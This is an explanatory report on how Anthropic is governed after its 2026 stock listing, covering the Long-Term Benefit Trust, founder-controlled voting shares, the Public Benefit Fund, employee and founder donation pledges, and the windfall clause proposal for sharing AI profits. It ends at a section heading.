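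Bypassing the board with an offer directly to stockholders would not give the buyer control either, because someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which cites CNBC.

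The trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale. Together, these vetoes protect the mission more than either would alone, at least against outsiders. They offer less protection if the founders themselves want to sell or to weaken the trust.

### How the trust can be changed or overruled

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers under the 2023 design:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on the change.
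- The trustees and the directors could agree on it, but only until the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic included the supermajority vote as a "failsafe" in case its experiment went wrong. Stockholders could use it against trustees whose decisions ruined the business, for example. But an investor might also want to use it against trustees who were doing what Anthropic had appointed them to do.

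Anthropic did not publish the required majority when it announced the trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The site later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

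Under the charter, changing the trust's rights required 75% of the general voting power before November 2025 and 85% from then on. From November 2025, a change could instead pass with 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the stock from the first major funding round and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Either way, 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a five-member board that meant four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to support a reduction in the trust's powers.

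The board requirement was a strong protection, though a determined group of stockholders might have found a way around it. AI Lab Watch considered the charter mildly reassuring but could not see the trust agreement, the separate document that governs the trustees. AI Lab Watch was especially concerned about a clause allowing the company and large, long-term stockholders to "enforce" the trust.

That clause is probably less threatening than it sounds. Enforcing a trust normally means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms, not telling them how to vote. Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows such a clause. The more serious problem is that if the trustees neglected the public, the people authorized by the trust agreement to take them to court would be the company and its stockholders, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain.

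According to Zvi, the listing gave the founders the power to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and only on special matters. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so an employee who has pledged a lot has much more influence than one who has pledged nothing.

There are reasons to trust such voters. People who have promised their shares to charity gain less personally from a higher share price, and many probably joined the company because they cared about its mission. They also know more about its models than public investors do. If the trustees made a serious mistake, these employees might be the best-informed people who could correct it.

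The employees are not independent of the founders, who run the company and can affect their careers. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive against the board, which lost despite its formal authority. Anthropic's structure gives a similar alliance of founders and staff a legal way to prevail. The employees are a real check on the founders when the two groups disagree, but a weak one when the founders are in a dispute with outsiders the staff hardly know.

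The 85% figure comes from the charter before the listing, when the voting stock differed from today's five classes, so it should not be taken as the current rule. If changing the trust took 85% of today's general vote, including the Class F share, the seven founders would start with 61.3% and need another 23.7 percentage points, or about 61% of the votes that other Class A holders have. Public investors could block the founders by voting together, but they could not reach 85% without Founder LLC. The "failsafe" would then no longer protect investors from the trustees unless the founders also wanted to use it.

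### How founder control ends

The founders' extra votes have no fixed expiry date, but they end if too few founders stay in Founder LLC. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, at the end of which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. This takes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half, from the day the number of founders falls below three.

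Departures before that point concentrate power among the founders who stay. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so when it has seven members, four can direct the Class F share. If four founders left, the remaining three would still control the share, and any two of them could cast 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. The requirement for three founders prevents one person from holding this power permanently.

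The word "continuing" could also matter in a dispute over whether a founder keeps their vote after the board dismisses them. If dismissal ends a founder's membership, the trust's directors could reduce the number of founders and might eventually end founder control. Otherwise, the directors could remove a founder from management, but that founder would keep their power over stockholder decisions.

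Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust does not choose and decide other general matters. The trust still elects a majority of the board. The founders and employees can no longer use their special shares to overrule the trust, so it should gain power at the same time as public investors do. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

That may be too late for the decisions Anthropic created the trust to influence. The company expects very powerful AI to arrive soon, and Zvi thinks founder control will last until well after that. The trust was meant to give someone without a financial stake the final say during the most critical period, but the founders will apparently be able to overrule it then if enough employees support them.

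### The case for founder control and the objections to it

Anthropic's main reason for the Class F share is that it trusts the founders. A draft of the prospectus seen by Reuters called the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. There is some evidence for this, since they left OpenAI together, were still together more than five years later, and have promised most of their wealth to charity. Anthropic's structure also spreads control among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public earlier in 2026.

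If a public company delays a profitable model for safety reasons, its share price may fall and investors may try to replace the directors responsible. The trust's right to choose a majority of the board already protects most directors from this. The Class F share protects the rest and prevents Class A holders from winning other votes that could pressure the board.

The new share terms also address an earlier objection, that Wall Street would be able to veto the company's safety mission. Gioino (2026) covered this objection in *Harvard Law* in June 2026, before Anthropic had published the terms. Class A holders have only 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot veto the mission on their own while the founders keep control. The founders now hold that veto, which is better for the mission only if they are more committed to it than investors would be.

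Investors object that they are paying for a company they can't influence. Anthropic concedes much of this in its prospectus, warning that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A stock, and that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors.

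Buyers knew the terms and could refuse to buy, and the offering still sold above its expected price range. But their consent helps little if the founders' judgment later gets worse. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, another founder-controlled company, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had raised those concerns at its annual meetings for years and asked for more attention to safety, but the insiders' control made it easier to ignore them. Anthropic's structure could have the same effect if its founders become overconfident.

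The most important criticism for the public is that the founders run the company and can also help overrule the people who supervise it. The Class F share lets the founders defeat investors on ordinary matters and use employees' support against the trust. Without it, the outcome of a dispute over safety between the trustees and the founders would depend heavily on what investors wanted. The trustees still have a considerable advantage, because their directors can act immediately while the founders would have to organize an override. But the trustees may hesitate to make a decision they know the founders can reverse.

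Membership in the founding group matters for the same reason. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often called a co-founder, but is not a member of Founder LLC and has no vote there. The public has no say in who joins the seven, and the trustees' power to choose directors does not extend to Founder LLC's membership as it stood at the listing.

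The board also faces pressure that doesn't come from shareholder votes. Google and Amazon have no general vote through their Class N shares, but Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. If the trust's directors held back a model for a year, Anthropic would earn less and still have to pay those bills. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before the offering added about $79 billion, so it could probably afford one such delay. A longer halt would be harder to sustain, even if the trustees and founders fully supported it.

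## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and share donations

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Founder LLC control Anthropic, but their special shares earn nothing they could pass on to the public. To share returns with the public, Anthropic relies on gifts of stock from the company, its employees and its seven co-founders. On October 18, 2026, a month before the listing, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The company said that, together with the other gifts, this would dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the "public good".

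| | Public Benefit Fund | Employee donations and company match | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Nearly 850 million | About 240 million from employees and more than 550 million from the company | About 1.34 billion |
| Value at the $83 offer price | $71 billion | $20 billion and $46 billion | $112 billion |
| Legal force | A company commitment that the company could reverse | A company obligation to match eligible donations | A public promise by seven people |
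| Who chooses the recipients | Anthropic | Each employee | Each founder |
| When money can arrive | Whenever Anthropic decides | For many employees, mostly from spring 2027 | Whenever each founder decides |

The number of employee shares is an estimate calculated from a dollar figure that TechCrunch published. The founders' number is 80% of the 1.68 billion shares they kept after the offering.

### What the fund may do

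The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic committed shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. The fund has since received nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. These are Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares.

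Anthropic has described the fund's purpose broadly. The fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic's main example is AI's effect on workers, where it thinks "bolder approaches may be needed". The company has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving in any country.

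Spending so far is small compared with the fund's assets. UA.News counts a $200 million pledge to study and address AI's effects on workers as the fund's first commitment, though Anthropic made the pledge before it announced the fund. The pledge is about 0.3% of the value of the fund's shares at the offer price. A $50 million gift to the city of San Francisco in November came from elsewhere in the company.

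### How the fund's stake can grow

The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline", according to The Business Times. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline as of October. UA.News reports that it is the offer price of $83, which would put the next threshold at about $124.50.

It is unclear from the quoted rule whether the steps compound. If each step is half of the original $83, the thresholds are $41.50 apart. If each threshold is 50% above the previous one, the gaps between them grow. The table assumes that the board adds the full 2 percentage points each time and that the company has 17 billion shares, of which 850 million is 5%.

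| Fund's stake | Share price needed, steps measured from $83 | Value of the stake | Share price needed, steps compounding | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $83 | $71 billion | $83 | $71 billion |
| 7% | $124.50 | $148 billion | $124.50 | $148 billion |
| 9% | $166 | $254 billion | $186.75 | $286 billion |
| 11% | $207.50 | $388 billion | $280.13 | $524 billion |
| 13% | $249 | $550 billion | $420.19 | $929 billion |

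The difference is large if Anthropic does well. If the share price tripled to $249, the fund would own 13% of the company with steps measured from $83, but only 9%, worth $381 billion, with steps that compound.

The phrase "above a set baseline" fits steps measured from $83 a little better. But that reading gives strange results at very high values. The fund would own 41% of Anthropic at ten times the offer price and all of it at about 25 times. If the steps compound, the fund would own 15% after a tenfold rise. Anthropic therefore probably means the steps to compound, has set a ceiling, or expects the board to stop adding shares at some point.

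The board's discretion matters under either reading, because the board can add less than 2% or nothing. OpenAI's warrant has a much higher threshold, but it belongs to a separate body, the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable right to the fund's additional shares.

New stock also dilutes the fund. Anthropic sold 956 million shares in the offering and planned to sell another $26 billion of stock privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, the private placements come to about 313 million shares. Adding both to 17 billion shares gives about 18.3 billion, worth the reported $1.5 trillion at that price. If those figures are right, the fund's 850 million shares were already down to about 4.7% of the company when trading began.

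### What it means for a company to own its own shares

The Public Benefit Fund's stock belongs to a company that Anthropic owns, so in economic terms Anthropic still owns the stock, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's stock belongs to a charity.

The company in the earlier example has 100 shares, worth $1 billion in total. If it creates five new shares and gives them to a subsidiary, no value leaves the company. The outside shareholders still own the whole business, including the subsidiary, and any dividend on the five new shares only moves money from one of the company's accounts to another.

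Now the subsidiary gives the five shares to a charity. Outsiders then hold 105 shares worth $9.52 million each, so the charity's five are worth $47.6 million. The original shareholders lose that amount. They would lose about as much if the subsidiary sold the shares at that price and donated the cash. If the company cancelled the five shares instead, the charity would get nothing and the original shareholders' stakes would keep their full value.

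Other shareholders therefore bear the cost when shares or cash leave the group. They may bear some of it earlier, because investors who expect the fund to give its shares away will pay less for the other shares. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Boston 25 News that announcing the fund before the offering helped investors "know what they're buying". He also said that Anthropic might pay for donations with future share sales or cash dividends.

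When the board adds 2% to the fund under the growth rule, it costs shareholders little or nothing at the time, apart from what they expect the fund to give away later. The fund's percentage could rise from 5% to 13% without any money reaching the public. Directors face a harder decision each time Anthropic wants to distribute something, because they must then take value from shareholders. Giving away all 850 million shares at the offer price would cost the other shareholders about $71 billion. A public benefit corporation's directors may do this, but the law does not require them to.

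### How the donation match works

Anthropic matches shares that its employees give to charity, at three to one for employees with longer tenure and one to one for newer employees. About half the staff take part, according to The New Indian Express.

Suppose an employee donates 1,000 shares at the offer price, worth $83,000. Under the three-to-one match, Anthropic adds 3,000 Class N shares, and the charity receives 4,000 shares worth $332,000. A long-serving employee thus gives up 25 cents, before any tax deduction, for every dollar that reaches a cause of their choice. Under the one-to-one match, the charity would receive 2,000 shares worth $166,000. The match fixes the number of shares, so if the price halves before the transfer, the gift is worth half as much.

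Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations on pledges made before September 30, 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees themselves may have pledged about $23 billion of stock at a price of around $95, which is about 242 million shares. If the reserve covers exactly those pledges, nearly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-to-one match:

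(154 million × 3) + (88 million × 1) = 550 million

The matching shares dilute other shareholders. When Anthropic issues 550 million new shares on top of 17 billion, a 1% stake falls to about 0.97%. Anthropic has also reported a large non-cash expense connected with its donations, which shows what Weinberg calls "the cost to shareholders" in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

The match has more legal force than the growth rule, because Anthropic describes it as an obligation and has set shares aside for it. But Anthropic owes the match only if employees keep their pledges. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

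Pledging also gives employees more of the Class E votes that Zvi describes, so they can gain influence over the company while directing a lot of money at little personal cost.

A small group will decide where this money goes. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them take part and no former employees do, the donations and the match together would average about $25 million per participant at the offer price. The amounts would vary widely, since early employees have far more stock than recent hires.

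TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do the most good. Outside shareholders pay for most of these gifts through the match but have no say in where they go. But several thousand donors are likely to support a wider range of causes than a single corporate committee would.

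### How quickly donations could reach working charities

A donation counts as complete when the shares reach a charity, but that charity may be only the host of a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told the Associated Press that people who work in AI see its effects and "are giving now". But Daffy benefits when people open accounts, and the law sets no deadline for emptying them.

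Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also sees reason to expect faster giving this time, because people who got rich from AI tend to believe its benefits and dangers are both near. But he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Recipients could also struggle to use so much money quickly. Kumar Garg, whose organization Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some charities have begun to prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, raised investment this year to supply more phones to people without one. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in global health and AI safety, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected more funding for such work.

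Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Early investors can add to the total going to charity without any promise from Anthropic.

### The founders' pledges

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offer price, the pledged shares were worth about $112 billion, more than the fund and the employees' donations combined. Financial Express lists each founder's holding at between 241 million and 245 million shares before the offering, so the seven pledges are about the same size. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

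In their public descriptions of the pledge, the founders have not named a charity or set a deadline. American courts sometimes enforce promises to charities, especially when a charity has relied on one, but no particular charity has an obvious claim if the pledge doesn't name a recipient. The founders can also choose causes unrelated to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children.

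The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the founders pledged to donate 80% of their equity, while The New Indian Express reports 80% of their wealth. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, and a pledge of wealth would clearly cover that cash, but a pledge of equity might not. The amount is small beside $112 billion, but the distinction would matter more if the founders sold much larger holdings before donating.

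### Votes over shares the founders have given away

People who give shares to charity normally give up the votes as well. Dario Amodei is an exception because he holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million donated shares, meaning the donor-advised funds that own the shares cannot withdraw his permission to vote them. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price.

These votes hardly matter for now, because they are about 0.03% of the general vote and Founder LLC already has 50.1%. The arrangement could become important if the founders used it for the rest of their pledges. The seven founders' own shares carry about 11% of the general vote, so the 80% they have promised to donate carries about 9%. If Founder LLC's special share disappeared, Class A holders would have the whole general vote, and the donated shares would carry about 18%. The founders could then give away most of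 their wealth and still be one of the largest voting groups in the company.

The proxies could also slow giving. A donor-advised fund usually has to sell shares to pay for grants, and buyers would not normally want shares whose votes belong to someone else. If a proxy ends when the fund sells, a founder who recommends a grant also gives up votes. Nothing suggests that Amodei has delayed a grant for this reason. The funds could easily avoid the conflict by voting the shares themselves or not voting at all.

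Federal limits on business holdings would probably not force such a fund to sell. 80% of a single founder's shares is a little over 1% of the company, by both value and votes. A donor-advised fund may own up to 2%, regardless of how many votes its donor holds elsewhere.

### The 20% and $156 billion figures

Anthropic's 20% and TechCrunch's $156 billion measure different things. The percentage includes the founders' pledges, and the dollar figure leaves them out.

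The 20% can be roughly reconstructed by comparing the reported share numbers with a total of 17 billion:

- The Public Benefit Fund has 5%.
- The founders' pledges come to about 8%.
- The company's match is a little over 3%.
- The employees' own donations are about 1.4%.

These add up to almost 18%. Pledges made after September 30, earlier donations or rounding could explain the rest of the 20%. More than half of this total comes from the personal holdings of founders and employees, so the company itself has committed only about 8% of its shares. The 20% excludes any shares the board may add to the fund later.

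TechCrunch got its $156 billion by adding about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's match. It used a share price of about $95, above the offer price of $83. The next table applies different prices to the same number of shares. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and rounding affects some totals.

| Share price | Fund | Employees | Company match | Total |
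|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | 35 | 10 | 23 | 68 |
| $83 | 71 | 20 | 46 | 136 |
| $95 | 81 | 23 | 52 | 156 |
| $124.50 | 106 | 30 | 68 | 204 |

Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion. At $124.50 a share, the board could also add 2% to the fund, worth about another $42 billion. At $95 a share, including the founders' pledges would bring the total to about $283 billion.

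These figures are all paper values. If the fund and the donors' accounts tried to sell 1.6 billion shares quickly, they would push the price down, since the public offering was only 980 million shares. The figures also depend on every employee keeping their pledge and Anthropic distributing everything in the fund, but only the employees' pledges involve a charity that will eventually own the shares.

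### Objections to the fund

In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, raises the most serious problem. Because the fund is an LLC, he says, it has no duty to give anything away, and Anthropic could take all the money back. A private foundation with the same $71 billion of stock would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year.

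It is also unclear who could enforce the promise. Stockholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, but the fund gives shares away at their expense. A state attorney general protects charitable assets, but shares inside an ordinary company's subsidiary are probably not charitable assets yet. Someone who bought all of Anthropic would also acquire the fund. The founders and the trust's directors can each block such a sale, but this protects the fund only as long as they are willing to use their vetoes for that purpose.

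Anthropic could fix much of this without turning the fund into a foundation. It could sign a contract committing it to a minimum yearly distribution, enforceable by an independent charity. It could also irrevocably transfer some of the shares to an outside body. Either step would reduce Anthropic's flexibility, which was its stated reason for choosing this structure.

Disclosure is another weakness. LLCs have to disclose much less than charities, and Anthropic announced the fund before explaining how it would choose recipients. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accused the company of seeking public favor "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that the announcement reflected "an intention to do things in the future rather than an act now". In October Anthropic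 promised to publish more about the fund's structure, governance and valuation thresholds in the following months.

The fund's first overseers include Anthropic co-founders, which adds to the concern about control. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that will decide whether to add shares, and Dario Amodei runs the company that owns the fund. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology leaders who assumed that their professional expertise made them wise donors. He recommended that Anthropic support effective existing nonprofits.

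The trust partly addresses the worry about the founders. The directors it elects could press the company to distribute more, and the trustees could replace directors who refused. But the trust has no separate vote on the fund's grants, and the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help.

### What the LLC form offers in return

The main advantage of an LLC is that, as Mittendorf points out, it can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. Charities such as GiveDirectly already send cash to poor households, but a charity would have more trouble paying a broad group whose members are not necessarily in need, such as everyone in an occupation that AI has disrupted. An LLC makes sense if Anthropic wants to compensate such workers, but Anthropic gains much less from the form if it mostly makes grants to nonprofits.

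Elon Musk suggested "giving the shares directly to the public". He also announced a plan to give every child in the United States one SpaceX share, worth about $150. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, estimated that this plan would cost roughly $10 billion and doubted that one share would do much for anybody. Dividing all of Anthropic's 850 million fund shares equally among about 340 million Americans would give each person two and a half shares, worth about $208 at the offer price. A fund that concentrates on people who lose work could give each of them much more, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

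The tax treatment also favors the public, at least at first. Anthropic gets no deduction when it puts shares into its own LLC and can claim one only when they reach a public charity, so taxpayers do not subsidize any delay in the Public Benefit Fund's spending. The founders and employees, by contrast, can normally take a deduction as soon as they give shares to a donor-advised fund, even if the money stays there for years. Madoff estimated that Musk could save about $7 billion in taxes by making the $10 billion gift through a charitable vehicle.

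Finally, the fund cannot vote its shares, so Anthropic's managers cannot use them to strengthen their control. This concedes less than it appears to, because Delaware law generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls. The restriction matters more for shares that leave the fund, since a charity that receives them cannot vote them either. An unaffiliated buyer generally can, so the fund's gifts may gradually create new voting shareholders outside the company.

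## Two research proposals: the windfall clause and open global investment

Nobody outside Anthropic can make its board add shares to the Public Benefit Fund. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed a stricter promise, in which AI companies would sign a commitment, long before becoming rich, to donate part of any extremely large profits. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out possible donation rates, the legal arguments and three bodies that could receive the money.

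The researchers worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and OpenAI was one of their funders. In a 2019 talk, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe traced their aim to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that developers should build advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. In 2025 Bostrom proposed open global investment, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies developing AGI. The windfall clause would pay people who own no shares but give them no vote. Open global investment offers money and usually votes, but mainly to those who can afford to invest.

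### How much a company would owe

The clause applies to a company's profit in a single year, before income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues count a profit as a windfall if it is at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could become outdated because the world economy may grow a lot before any company earns a windfall, especially if AI speeds up growth.

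Their illustrative rates work like income tax brackets.

| Part of the year's profit | Rate owed on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

Suppose a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. (Both figures are in 2010 dollars, and the second comes from an OECD forecast.) The company would owe:

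- nothing on the first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, about 9.8% of the profit. Even a company that earned 10% of GWP would owe only about 18% of its profit. The 50% rate applies to profit above 10% of GWP, a level O'Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any company reaching.

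*The Windfall Clause* found no company in history that had earned profits of 1% of gross world product. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06%, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only existing business above 0.1%. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company would start to owe money at a profit of $120 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion. The small payments between those two thresholds would give everyone practice with the system and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

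The amount owed depends heavily on the size of the world economy. If AI doubled GWP in the example to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would fall below the 1% threshold, and the company would owe $44.6 billion instead of $488 billion. Competition would also reduce the total. If GWP stayed at $268 trillion and two companies earned $2.5 trillion each, they would owe $44.6 billion between them. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly worried about a world in which one or a few companies dominate, and their rates would collect little if several very profitable companies shared the market.

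The researchers suggest several alternatives to these rates, including strict caps like OpenAI's. In another version, a company would issue stock to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. OpenAI's warrant and the growth rule for Anthropic's fund resemble this version.

### Why a company might sign

The promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount each payment by 10% for every year of delay, which gives a present cost of $64.9 billion if the windfall happens, or an expected cost of $649 million given the 1% chance. After adjusting for inflation, that was about 60% more than the drugmaker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

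Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year, rather than multiplying by 0.9. Dividing gives an expected cost of about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either amount, but the expected cost rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. If the company had a 10% chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the researchers' method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion.

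The companies most likely to earn a windfall therefore have the least financial reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize this and call the project time-sensitive. They also argue that, if managers act in shareholders' interests, signing is evidence that a company does not expect enormous profits soon.

A company could benefit from the promise long before it had to pay. It might attract customers and researchers who care about its social effects. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. The promise might also reduce pressure to tax the company heavily or nationalize it.

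The political motive has a historical precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The company made this offer after earning the money and chose the amount itself, whereas a windfall clause would fix the amount beforehand.

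### Whether directors may lawfully sign

Directors of a Delaware company may give its money to charity if they reasonably believe the gift helps the company, and courts usually defer to their judgment. The gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the court did not decide which figure was right.

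The payment in the $5 trillion example would be just within the 10% guide, but payments on larger windfalls would exceed it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later produced a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year. The options would have been far too generous if anyone had known their future value, but they were probably reasonable at the time.

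This argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, because the expected cost is no longer small. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point out that they are now public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom to make such a promise than directors of a conventional company have.

A shareholder who objected would probably have to sue within three years of the signing, because Delaware courts normally treat the signing of a contract as the possible wrong, not each payment under it. A judge asked to stop the payments would also have to consider the charity's contractual rights, which courts are very reluctant to take away from an innocent party.

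The charity's own right to enforce the promise looks fairly strong. American courts tend to enforce pledges to charities. California and New York usually require someone to have acted in reliance on the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up an organization to receive the money would be enough. The clause therefore has an important advantage over the pledges of Anthropic's founders, which name no recipient. But it is a new kind of contract, so the argument for its legality rests on analogies with ordinary gifts and pledges.

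The researchers also looked briefly at China, where company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities". This requirement is favorable to a windfall clause but unenforceable. They call their analysis preliminary because none of them is an expert in Chinese law.

### Who would receive and govern the money

A windfall clause needs a recipient that companies will accept and the public can trust with hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

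- A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that improve people's lives most. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and they could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries.
- A *Windfall Trust* would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay out the money or invest it, and beneficiaries could take them to court.
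- An *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to use AI for widely agreed aims, such as the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share control of the body that oversees the teams.

Equal payments would be small at first. If the trust divided $488 billion a year among 10 billion people, each would receive about $49. That would help a very poor family but would not replace anyone's wages. An expert fund could concentrate the money where it does more good, but most people would have no personal claim on it and little say in how the experts spend it.

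O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how to hold the recipient accountable. They borrow legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. The outside party would not need an attorney general's permission.

Some people would prefer governments to tax a windfall and spend the money democratically. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more legitimacy and suggest that the clause should give way to a well-designed global tax. They think a voluntary promise is easier to achieve, because only the company has to agree, and more likely to help people abroad, because national taxes mainly benefit the taxing country's own citizens. *Democratising AI* (2023), a review of ways to share AI's profits, presents the clause as a middle way because taxes may not be enough if major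 AI labs monopolize windfall profits.

### What has happened to the idea since

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, started designing a fund that could receive windfall payments. The fund, described in the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, would entitle everyone on earth to a share and pay the most economically vulnerable people first. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

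That nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust, has interests beyond the original clause. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Trust, calls the original clause "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. Yelizarova suggests other sources of money, including equity stakes in AI companies and taxes on gains from AI. Another idea is to make businesses that automate much of their workforce pay into a global fund in return for continued access to advanced AI. AI developers would have to impose that condition together, since customers could otherwise switch to a developer that did not.

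The Trust now works largely on public policy. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents proposals for governments preparing for economic disruption. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the Trust a "policy accelerator", and IACC's *Adrian Brown* lists job losses, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue among the Trust's subjects. The Trust could help a government collect and distribute AI profits, but no company has promised it a windfall.

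No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In the March 2023 forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks reported knowing of no company that had made such a promise and created a legally binding trust for the money. The lack of signatories is fairly strong evidence against the claim that signing would be in a company's own interest, at least without more pressure from employees or the public.

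### Ways to avoid payment

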